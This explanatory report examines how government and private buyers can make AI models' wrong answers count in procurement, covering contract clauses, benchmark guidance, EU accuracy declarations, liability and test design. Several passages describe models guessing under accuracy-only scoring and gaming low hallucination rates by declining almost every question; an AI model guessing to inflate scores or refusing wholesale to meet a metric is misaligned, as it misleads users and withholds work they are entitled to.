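An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including the instructions a vendor gives its model for handling incomplete or contradictory information, and scores for "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy" on ambiguous and straightforward questions. Because of the "or", a vendor could supply accuracy alone. Ambiguous questions also test something other than how a model handles gaps in its knowledge. "Who was president in 1990?" is ambiguous because it doesn't name a country. A request for an obscure chemist's date of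 birth is clear, but the model may not know the answer.

The most useful provision for a buyer worried about guessing is a footnote that allows agencies to compare offers using vendors' disclosures, as long as the solicitation (the document inviting bids) lists the relevant criteria. An agency is therefore allowed, but not required, to announce that it will award points for a low error rate, and a careful model could win on those points.

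OMB's memo tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment. This supports ending the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it, so a vendor deciding now how to train its models for 2028 can't assume it will still apply.

Low prices weaken the threat further. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, reports that OpenAI's federal contract cost $1 and that xAI was supplying Grok for $0.42 per agency over 18 months. Withholding such small sums would not deter a vendor, though excluding it from government work might. A White House official told senators that the repercussions for selling an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". As of March 2026, Hickok had seen no sign of such repercussions, although civil society groups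 had complained to OMB about Grok's false and inflammatory outputs.

### How the duty changed on its way into contracts

The definitions in the Energy Department's letter repeat the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, but the clause that binds contractors replaces it with "documented limitations". The duty then applies to the vendor's documentation rather than the model's answers. A contractor could comply by listing the subjects on which its model is unreliable and warning users to check, even if the model still answered questions about those subjects without expressing uncertainty. The list would still help staff who read it decide what to verify.

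The letter also tells contracting staff to include minimum accuracy thresholds in solicitations. Such a minimum can exclude a careful model. On SimpleQA, a 40% cut-off would have excluded Claude Opus 4.5 but admitted two models that gave many more wrong answers. The general phrase "performance thresholds" also allows the department to set a maximum error rate, which could keep out models that guess heavily.

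In the warranty, the contractor promises "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs, including benchmark tests and safeguards against invented content. The warranty doesn't cover results, so a contractor could keep that promise and still deliver a model that gets a fifth of its answers wrong. If the government reports repeated or systemic errors, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at no charge within an agreed period. If the contractor fails to fix a material breach, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure for future bids.

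One sentence in the clause comes closer to forbidding overconfidence. It prohibits the contractor from designing or configuring the system so that it "obscures or misrepresents the limits of the system's reliability". A model that states guesses and well-established facts in the same tone arguably does this. But the sentence appears under the heading "Human accountability", next to an acknowledgement that all outputs are advisory, so a contractor would probably reply that officials had been warned.

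GSA's draft keeps the duty to acknowledge uncertainty and adds regular checks of the system's outputs against verified factual sources. The checks exclude outputs produced under the contract, presumably to keep vendors away from government data, so they would miss the answers that agency staff receive.

Agencies often buy models through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained them. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that GSA's requirements would extend down the supply chain to developers with no direct government contract. In principle, the duty could then reach the people who choose training rewards. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A company that lets anyone download its model may have no contract with the reseller, and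 so no reason to accept the terms. The clause was still a draft when the comment period closed on 3 August 2026.

### Testing before purchase

An earlier memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), probably does more to reduce reliance on published scores. It requires agencies, "to the greatest extent practicable", to test proposed systems before choosing one. For independent evaluations, agencies must define the test data themselves. The data should resemble what the system will process in use, and the vendor shouldn't have access to it. This prevents the vendor from tuning a model to the questions or publicising only its best results.

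OMB leaves the scoring to each agency, so an agency can count only right answers. But OMB requires agencies to consider carefully whether a measure reflects the outcome they want before they tie incentive payments to it. A bonus for accuracy would fail that test in any office where a wrong answer does more damage than no answer.

The memo also encourages agencies to require that each new version of a model meet performance standards before it replaces the old one, and to have the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. This is a sensible precaution against changes in how often a model guesses. An agency that chose GPT-5.1 because it guessed less could have been using GPT-5.2 a month later, with a much higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at the highest setting, and a standard based on accuracy alone wouldn't have detected the change.

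Hickok criticises the December memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves, setting no minimum level of detail for model cards and not requiring independent testing. The April memo, which the December memo was written to complement, partly addresses the last criticism because its testing rules still apply. But those rules let a vendor run the tests itself where the agency thinks that appropriate, provided the agency monitors the work closely and gets enough detail to verify or reproduce the results if practicable.

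Her point about existing contracts is stronger. OMB's testing rules cover solicitations issued from about 30 September 2025, and older contracts only when an agency renews or extends them. xAI signed its federal contract in September 2025, so the rules probably didn't cover it at first. The December memo asks agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

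Models trained with penalties for wrong answers abstained mainly on questions they would have got wrong, so vendors can at least partly meet a rule requiring this behaviour. Hickok therefore goes too far in also arguing that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is true and are designed to keep users engaged rather than to admit uncertainty.

Agencies may soon get expert help with comparing AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announces that CAISI, the US standards agency's AI testing centre, will support evaluation on USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and compare models. According to MeriTalk, CAISI will select and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests. If CAISI showed error rates and abstentions beside accuracy, many agencies would see them without having to ask vendors.

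### Official advice on benchmarks

NIST has been drafting general, voluntary advice on this kind of testing. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The advice is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also hopes that better evaluations will inform purchasing decisions.

The draft includes a practice on "qualified claims", which means reporting a result together with its limits. Princeton University's comment supports this and suggests that testers also shouldn't present a single run as proof that an agent is reliable, and should distinguish tools that assist a person from tools that work alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

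The comment also points out that the draft doesn't ask testers to record how confident a model is, and recommends measuring calibration. Measuring calibration wouldn't change the score for "I don't know", because a tester could report calibration in full and still give that answer zero. NIST appears not to have finalised the draft by early December 2026.

NIST has published a companion report in final form, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which describes how to calculate the margin of error on a model's score. It separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions that the benchmark represents. Using results from 22 models, NIST found that some pairs differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider range. A buyer who cares about new questions shouldn't rank one model in such a pair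 above the other. The report can therefore help procurement staff avoid overconfidence in a score, but it doesn't address whether the model is overconfident in its answers.

In August 2026, NIST invited comments on a further draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests around their own goals. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the draft applies Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks. A hospital could follow the method and make unsafe answers its main measure, but a less careful buyer could also follow it and choose accuracy.

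In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose ten members include Britain and Australia, published joint advice for independent testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises them to match their measures to the purpose of the test. In hiring, for example, a company might care most about not missing good candidates, or about filtering out unqualified ones. The guide also warns that automated marking can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". This means testers may choose to measure what a machine can easily score, and accuracy is among the easiest things to score.

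Yet the guide has no term for a model declining to answer because it doesn't know. It defines refusals as the result of safeguards against misuse, and mentions calibration only when advising testers to check the program that marks the answers. Testers measuring the upper limit of a model's ability may also need to adjust their prompts to reduce refusals. That is reasonable when measuring what a model knows, and it can be fairer to careful models, as the instruction to guess was to GPT-5-mini. But a buyer who saw only those results wouldn't learn how the model behaves when it isn't urged to answer.

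### The European duty to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act will require vendors of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Under Article 15 of the Act, they must also declare that level, and the measures used, in the instructions that come with the system.

The duty isn't in force yet. The law firm Cooley explains that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply.

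Article 15 doesn't mention calibration or abstention, which is an important gap for systems that can decline to answer. Suppose one system answers 600 of 1,000 cases and gets 570 right, while another answers all 1,000 and gets 800 right. The first vendor could honestly declare 95% accuracy on the cases its system answered, or 57% on all of them. The second would declare 80% either way. Which product looks better depends on which cases are counted, and the law lets vendors choose the measure until standards settle it.

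The Act offers some protection against abuse of that choice. Its preamble, in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, urges providers to communicate expected performance in a form "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". A preamble guides how courts read a law but doesn't create duties. The Commission also has to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy. If those reported right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, the duty to declare accuracy would give European buyers most of what they need to spot a model that guesses instead of abstaining.

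### Who pays for a confident mistake

Private buyers depend mainly on their contracts, and standard terms leave them with most of the cost of a model's errors. In 2025, the business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic provided the service "as is", made the customer responsible for checking outputs and capped most liability at roughly the fees paid over the previous year. A company that spent $50,000 on a model and lost $2 million because of an invented figure could generally have recovered no more than $50,000. To recover even that, it would have had to show that the vendor had broken a promise, and neither vendor had promised a specific error rate.

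The same vendors did agree to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' outputs. They were therefore willing to accept some responsibility for what the models produced, at least where it helped win large customers. A buyer with enough bargaining power might get similar protection against factual errors.

Buyers may also have to compensate other people. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because its website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said.

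A supplier that sells finished work has less room to pass on the cost of a model's mistakes. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the final instalment on a government contract worth about A$440,000. Its report cited publications that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, and Deloitte acknowledged using an OpenAI model for part of the work. Because the government had bought a report, not access to a model, it only had to judge whether the report was good enough. Buying checked work costs more than buying a model, but it gives the supplier a financial reason to choose a model that makes fewer mistakes, or to catch the ones it makes.

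These arrangements affect which models are selected, as well as how fair the contracts are. If vendors had to pay for wrong answers, a model that guessed often would be more expensive to sell. Under the standard terms, its errors cost the vendor money only if customers notice them and leave.

### Putting a price on errors

A contract can change this with a service level, a promised standard of performance backed by refunds. Vendors commonly offer one for uptime. A service level for errors is harder to write because the parties must agree on what counts as an error, who decides and which answers to check.

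A contract's payment formula can also reward guessing, as accuracy scoring does. Suppose a company pays a supplier $1 for each customer enquiry its model resolves, with no deduction for mistakes. Of 1,000 enquiries, the model can correctly answer 700 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The supplier earns $700 if the model passes the other 300 to a human, and $775 on average if it guesses. If the contract instead deducts $3 for each wrong answer, the supplier earns only $100 on average when the model guesses.

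However, the supplier loses money only for mistakes the company notices. If the company catches one wrong answer in five, the $3 deduction averages 60 cents per wrong answer. Guessing then brings in $640. Passing on the difficult enquiries still pays better, but guessing now breaks even at a 37.5% chance of being right, down from 75%. To restore the original incentive, the company would have to deduct $15 for each mistake it found, or check more answers.

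A simple cap on errors favours overcautious models instead, since a model can meet it by declining every question. A contract avoids this if it pays for right answers as well as deducting for wrong ones.

### False claims about accuracy

Regulators can act when a vendor advertises a figure it can't support. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it calculated them or have an independent auditor support them.

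A hospital could hardly have checked the claim. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The claim also covers only severe hallucinations, so the summaries could contain any number of lesser errors. An explanation of the measure is therefore more useful to a buyer than the figure itself, and the settlement was right to focus on the explanation.

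The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the commission alleged that independent testing had found 53% on general writing, little better than guessing whether a text was AI-written. The resulting order barred the company from making claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence.

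Both cases concerned figures that regulators considered untrue. A vendor is in a much safer position if it truthfully advertises 53% accuracy on AA-Omniscience but leaves out that its model answered 41% of the questions wrongly. Misleading omissions can break consumer protection law, but a regulator would have to show that the missing figure mattered to buyers, and leaving it out is common.

The Pieces and Workado cases also show a drawback of asking vendors for error rates. Rewarding low published rates encourages vendors to define errors narrowly, just as rewarding accuracy encourages them to supply models that guess.

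### Insurance

Insurers care how often a model is wrong because they pay when a covered mistake does damage. In May 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun covering losses from faulty AI tools through a company called Armilla. The policy compares a model's performance with an initial assessment. It might pay if a chatbot that had been right 95% of the time fell to 85%.

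This kind of insurance covers a decline in a model's performance. A model that was wrong 15% of the time from the start would be performing as expected, so its owner would bear the losses. The initial assessment could still discourage guessing if the insurer charged more for models with high error rates, but not if it measured only accuracy.

Other insurers have moved to limit their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. A business whose insurer adopts them may not be insured for some of the harm its chatbot causes, and its contract with the vendor is unlikely to cover those losses.

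## Tests that make wrong answers count in a purchase

A tender or contract can penalise wrong answers only if the buyer can count them and knows how much weight to give each one. The buyer can find out both by running its own test. The hardest part is usually deciding how much harm a mistake does.

### What a wrong answer costs

The penalty L is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. The buyer should measure both against what happens when the model says "I don't know". Suppose a model answers employees' questions about a company's expenses policy. If it abstains, a colleague spends $6 worth of time looking up the answer. If it's right, it saves the colleague that time. If it's wrong, the company loses $30 on average, counting the many mistakes that someone quickly corrects and the few that end in a dispute.

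Compared with an abstention, a right answer saves $6 and a wrong one costs an extra $24. L is the ratio of the two:

L = (cost of a wrong answer − cost of an abstention) / (cost of an abstention − cost of a right answer) = (30 − 6) / (6 − 0) = 4

By the break-even rule, the model should then answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

This formula also includes the cost of unanswered questions. If the colleague is a tax specialist whose time costs $12 per question, L falls to 1.5 and the break-even point to 60%, although mistakes do as much damage as before. A buyer who considers only the damage will set L too high and pay specialists to answer questions that the model would probably have got right. When an automatic check catches every bad answer within seconds, a wrong answer costs hardly more than an abstention, so L is close to zero and accuracy is a reasonable score.

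Few organisations know these costs precisely, but a rough range is often enough. The buyer can ask the people who would deal with the mistakes for a low and a high estimate, then check whether both lead to the same choice of model. If the model will do several kinds of work, each may need its own penalty for wrong answers.

### Questions and instructions

The questions should come from real work, such as a random sample of last year's help-desk enquiries with answers that staff have since confirmed. A few questions should have no answer, perhaps because the policy doesn't cover the case or the relevant document is missing. The share of unanswerable questions should match real work, since a test full of them favours a model that declines every question. A second person should check the answer key before the test, because even professional testers make mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint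 Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) corrects the answers to two questions in a small test of reading long documents.

The buyer should also keep the questions private, although leaks may matter less than buyers fear. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on public and private AA-Omniscience questions in October, the average net score differed by only 0.2 points between the two sets. But a vendor bidding for a large contract has a stronger reason to train on any sample it receives. The better reason to use private questions is that they resemble the work the buyer is paying for.

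Buyers should test the exact service they would be buying, at the reasoning effort they plan to pay for and with the same documents and search tools. Companies that host open-weight models sometimes save money by storing the weights less precisely or limiting the length of answers. When Artificial Analysis compared 103 hosted services with its own copies of the same models, 24 of the services scored significantly lower.

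Each question should state the scoring rule. With L = 4, the instruction could read, "A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and 'I don't know' earns 0, so answer only if you are more than 80% sure." Small differences in wording have sharply changed how often small models abstain, so part of the test is worth repeating with a second version. Employees won't type the penalty into every question, but the buyer can often put it in the standing instructions that accompany every request. If that isn't possible, the buyer should run the test without the rule.

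Agents that carry out whole tasks need a way to give up. In the office-work test AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis gives agents a separate command for abandoning an impossible task and warns them not to use it to avoid difficult work. A buyer could include a similar command in its test and count honest use of it as an abstention.

### Marking

Markers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and they need a rule for borderline cases before they start. For example, "Probably 14 days, but check with payroll" could count as an answer if most employees would act on it without checking. If language models do the marking, they should come from more than one company. Artificial Analysis divides AA-Briefcase marking among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce judges' bias towards their own model families.

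The buyer can test the markers by mixing in answers it knows are wrong. If the markers catch eight out of ten, the models' real error rates are probably about a quarter higher than the measured ones.

The results should give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, each with a margin of error, followed by the score at the chosen L. The buyer should announce in advance that this score decides the result, because otherwise people may just quote the accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that this happened to SimpleQA, despite its creators' intentions.

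### Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon?

The published AA-Omniscience results are enough for a first estimate. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58% right at high reasoning effort and has a hallucination rate of 11%. This means it answers 11% of the remaining 42% wrongly, or about 4.6% of all the questions. The 4% hallucination rate that put Carbon first in December was for its medium setting. Both models are on general sale, Carbon since 10 November, according to Franzen's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026).

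The table also includes Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to selected users in September. The last column gives the penalty at which a model scores no better than one that never answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Ties with never answering at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79% | 12% | 9% | L = 6.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 4.6% | 37% | L = 12.6 |
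| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2.1% | 50% | L = 23 |

Fable scores 79 − 12L and Carbon scores 58 − 4.6L. They tie when 21 = 7.4L, or L ≈ 2.8, so Fable is the better choice below that value and Carbon is better above it. Because the published figures are rounded, the true crossover could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 3.2. Fable does worse than a program that always says "I don't know" once L passes 6.6, and Carbon does too once L passes about 12.6. For a buyer with access to Argon, it is a better choice than Carbon when L is above roughly 4.

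If the expenses questions were as hard as these, each hundred would cost the company about $414 with Fable, $362 with Carbon and $600 with no model. If a specialist had to handle the abstentions at $12 each, Fable would become the cheaper model despite giving more wrong answers, at $468 compared with $587 for Carbon.

These results aren't enough to choose a model. The models answered from memory, whereas a company would normally give them its policy documents, and the test didn't tell them the penalty for wrong answers. If an instruction stating L = 4 led Fable to withhold half its wrong answers and five of its right ones, its score would rise from 31 to 50, compared with Carbon's current 40. Only a test that states the scoring rule in the question can show whether Fable would do this.

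### How many questions

A small test can easily miss a five-point difference in error rates. The table gives the number of questions a buyer needs for an 80% chance of detecting one, if both models answer the same questions and the buyer uses the usual 5% significance level. The number depends on whether the models make the same mistakes, because a question that both get wrong doesn't help to distinguish them.

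| Error rates | Unrelated mistakes | Other model shares 60% of the better model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 440 | 280 |
| 12% and 7% | 540 | 330 |
| 20% and 15% | 910 | 530 |

Comparing penalised scores can take many more questions, because each mistake changes the total so much. With L = 4, Carbon leads Fable by about nine points on the published figures. If the models' results were unrelated, the standard error of that lead on 500 questions would also be about nine points, and detecting the lead reliably would take about 4,000 questions. However, choosing the wrong model does little harm near the crossover. In the expenses example, the difference is about 50 cents a question.

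Asking a model the same questions repeatedly reduces the error from variation in its answers but, as with AIME, not the error from which questions were chosen. Artificial Analysis narrowed the average margin of error on its long-document test from ±4.7 points to ±2.6 by increasing the repeats from 10 to 25, correcting the answer key and changing the marker. The statistical models that NIST recommends also account for each question's difficulty, and so make better use of the data. A buyer without a statistician should generally spend its budget on more questions before more repeats.

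A small organisation can avoid most of the marking by running both models on several hundred real questions and checking only those where their responses differ. Suppose it finds 24 questions that exactly one model got wrong, and the first model got 18 of them wrong. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, so the second model probably makes fewer mistakes. This method misses mistakes that the models share, so the buyer should also mark a random sample of the matching answers.

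If even that is too much work, several similar organisations could each contribute 100 questions to a shared test, or a single buyer could test only for mistakes serious enough to rule a model out. Finding no such mistakes in 100 questions is reassuring but limited evidence, since a model that makes them on 3% of questions has about a 5% chance of passing.

### Other ways to score the same test

Not every buyer needs a score built around L. In the table, R and W are the percentages of questions answered right and wrong.

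| Score | Formula | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | R − W | A mistake does about as much harm as a right answer does good |
| Coverage at a fixed error rate | The largest share of questions answered while mistakes stay below a set share of the answers | A rule or contract caps errors |
| Brier score | The average of (p − o)², where p is the stated chance of being right and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one | Users see the model's confidence and act on it |
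| Hallucination-gated pass rate | The average share of judges who pass a piece of work on every criterion, counting work with a material hallucination as zero | The model produces finished documents |

Net score is simple, but it doesn't show how often a model answers. A model that gets 60% right and 40% wrong scores 20, and so does one that gets 20% right and abstains on everything else. Net score also sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 1 for everyone. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it ranked Grok 4 first on accuracy and Claude 4.1 Opus first on net score. In December 2026 Fable 5.2 leads on both, and a buyer would choose a different model only if the penalty were nearly 3 or higher.

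To measure coverage at a fixed error rate, the buyer needs a confidence figure for every answer. The buyer sorts the answers from most to least confident and works down the list. If the top 60 out of 100 include three mistakes and the top 80 include eight, a model limited to 5% errors can cover 60% of the questions. But three mistakes in 60 answers are consistent with a true error rate anywhere between about 1% and 14%, so the buyer should choose the cut-off on one set of questions and check it on another. A vendor can also score well by handling the easy questions reliably and leaving all the hard ones to staff, so the buyer should look at which questions remain as well as how many.

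The Brier score, where lower is better, gives a model its best average score when its stated probability matches the true chance that its answer is right. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A stated probability of 60% gives an average score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Stating 90% raises this to 0.33, and stating 100% raises it to 0.40.

However, a model that is usually wrong can get a very good Brier score by stating low confidence. A model that gets 5% of the questions right and always states 5% confidence scores about 0.05, while one that gets 80% right and always states 80% scores 0.16. Lower scores are better, so a buyer who went by them would choose the nearly useless model. One remedy is to give both models the same list of true and false statements and ask how likely each is to be true. Neither model can then improve its score by giving obviously wrong answers.

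Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 uses the fourth kind of score on 120 private legal tasks, such as writing memos and summarising depositions. In September, a single language model marked the work criterion by criterion. In the new version, Artificial Analysis also checks each document against its sources, and even a memo that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This suits legal work, where one invented clause can ruin an otherwise good document. It is also demanding, because a memo with 50 factual statements, each with a 1% chance of being materially false, has only about a 60% chance of containing no such error.

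But under this rule, an agent scores zero whether it submits a document with an invented clause or submits nothing. L is therefore still zero for a whole task, and an agent that doubts its work loses nothing by submitting it. A law firm could fix this by subtracting points for voided work. It should also watch for vague writing, since an agent can avoid some hallucinations by making fewer statements that can be checked. Requiring every criterion to be met limits this but may not prevent it.

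### Models that hardly answer

The hallucination rate is the easiest of these measures to game by refusing to answer, because a program that never answered would have a rate of zero. In September's *AA-Omniscience* results, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, which means it answered at most 1% of all the questions wrongly. It almost certainly answered few correctly, too, since Gemma 3 4B, with about four times as many parameters, got only 8% right in March. If MiniCPM5-1B also got 8% right, it answered about nine questions in every hundred.

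December's ranking has the same problem. Artificial Analysis puts LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, third at 8%, just behind two of Google's largest models. A buyer reading only that list could mistake LFM3-1.7B for a serious rival to them.

A heavy penalty can have the same effect on a vendor that knows it in advance. On its published results, Fable 5.2 would gain 29 points at L = 9 by declining every question. The buyer should include a hypothetical model that never answers in every comparison and reject any model that doesn't clearly beat it. The buyer can also require a minimum share of questions answered correctly. This works better than requiring a minimum share answered, which a model can reach by guessing. The minimum should be low enough to exclude only useless models, because a higher one would reward guessing again.

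### Have such tests changed anything?

There is no well-documented case of a buyer choosing a different model because a test penalised wrong answers. The closest case is that of Harvey, which sells legal software built on other companies' models and worked with Artificial Analysis on the new LAB-AA rule. Harvey evidently wanted hallucinations to count, but that doesn't show that it switched models as a result.

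Testers have started to change their formats. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index now includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam that let the model decline to answer. It also tests whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are moved or reworded.

Google has benefited from scoring that counts hallucinations. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on the general index partly to lower hallucinations. Argon scored 53, which was 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fall in the hallucination rate from about 50% to 4% would account for only about two of those points, but that is more than Argon's one-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. News coverage also mentioned low hallucination. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the frontier model least likely to hallucinate,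 although Artificial Analysis had reported a lower hallucination rate for Argon a few days earlier.

When Google moved from Argon to Carbon, it accepted more mistakes in exchange for more right answers. Artificial Analysis reports that accuracy rose from 48% to 58% and the hallucination rate from 4% to 11%, which means wrong answers rose from about two to nearly five per hundred questions. At the weights Artificial Analysis (2026) uses, the higher accuracy adds one point to the index and the higher hallucination rate subtracts about a third of a point. A customer with an L of 10 would have preferred Argon.
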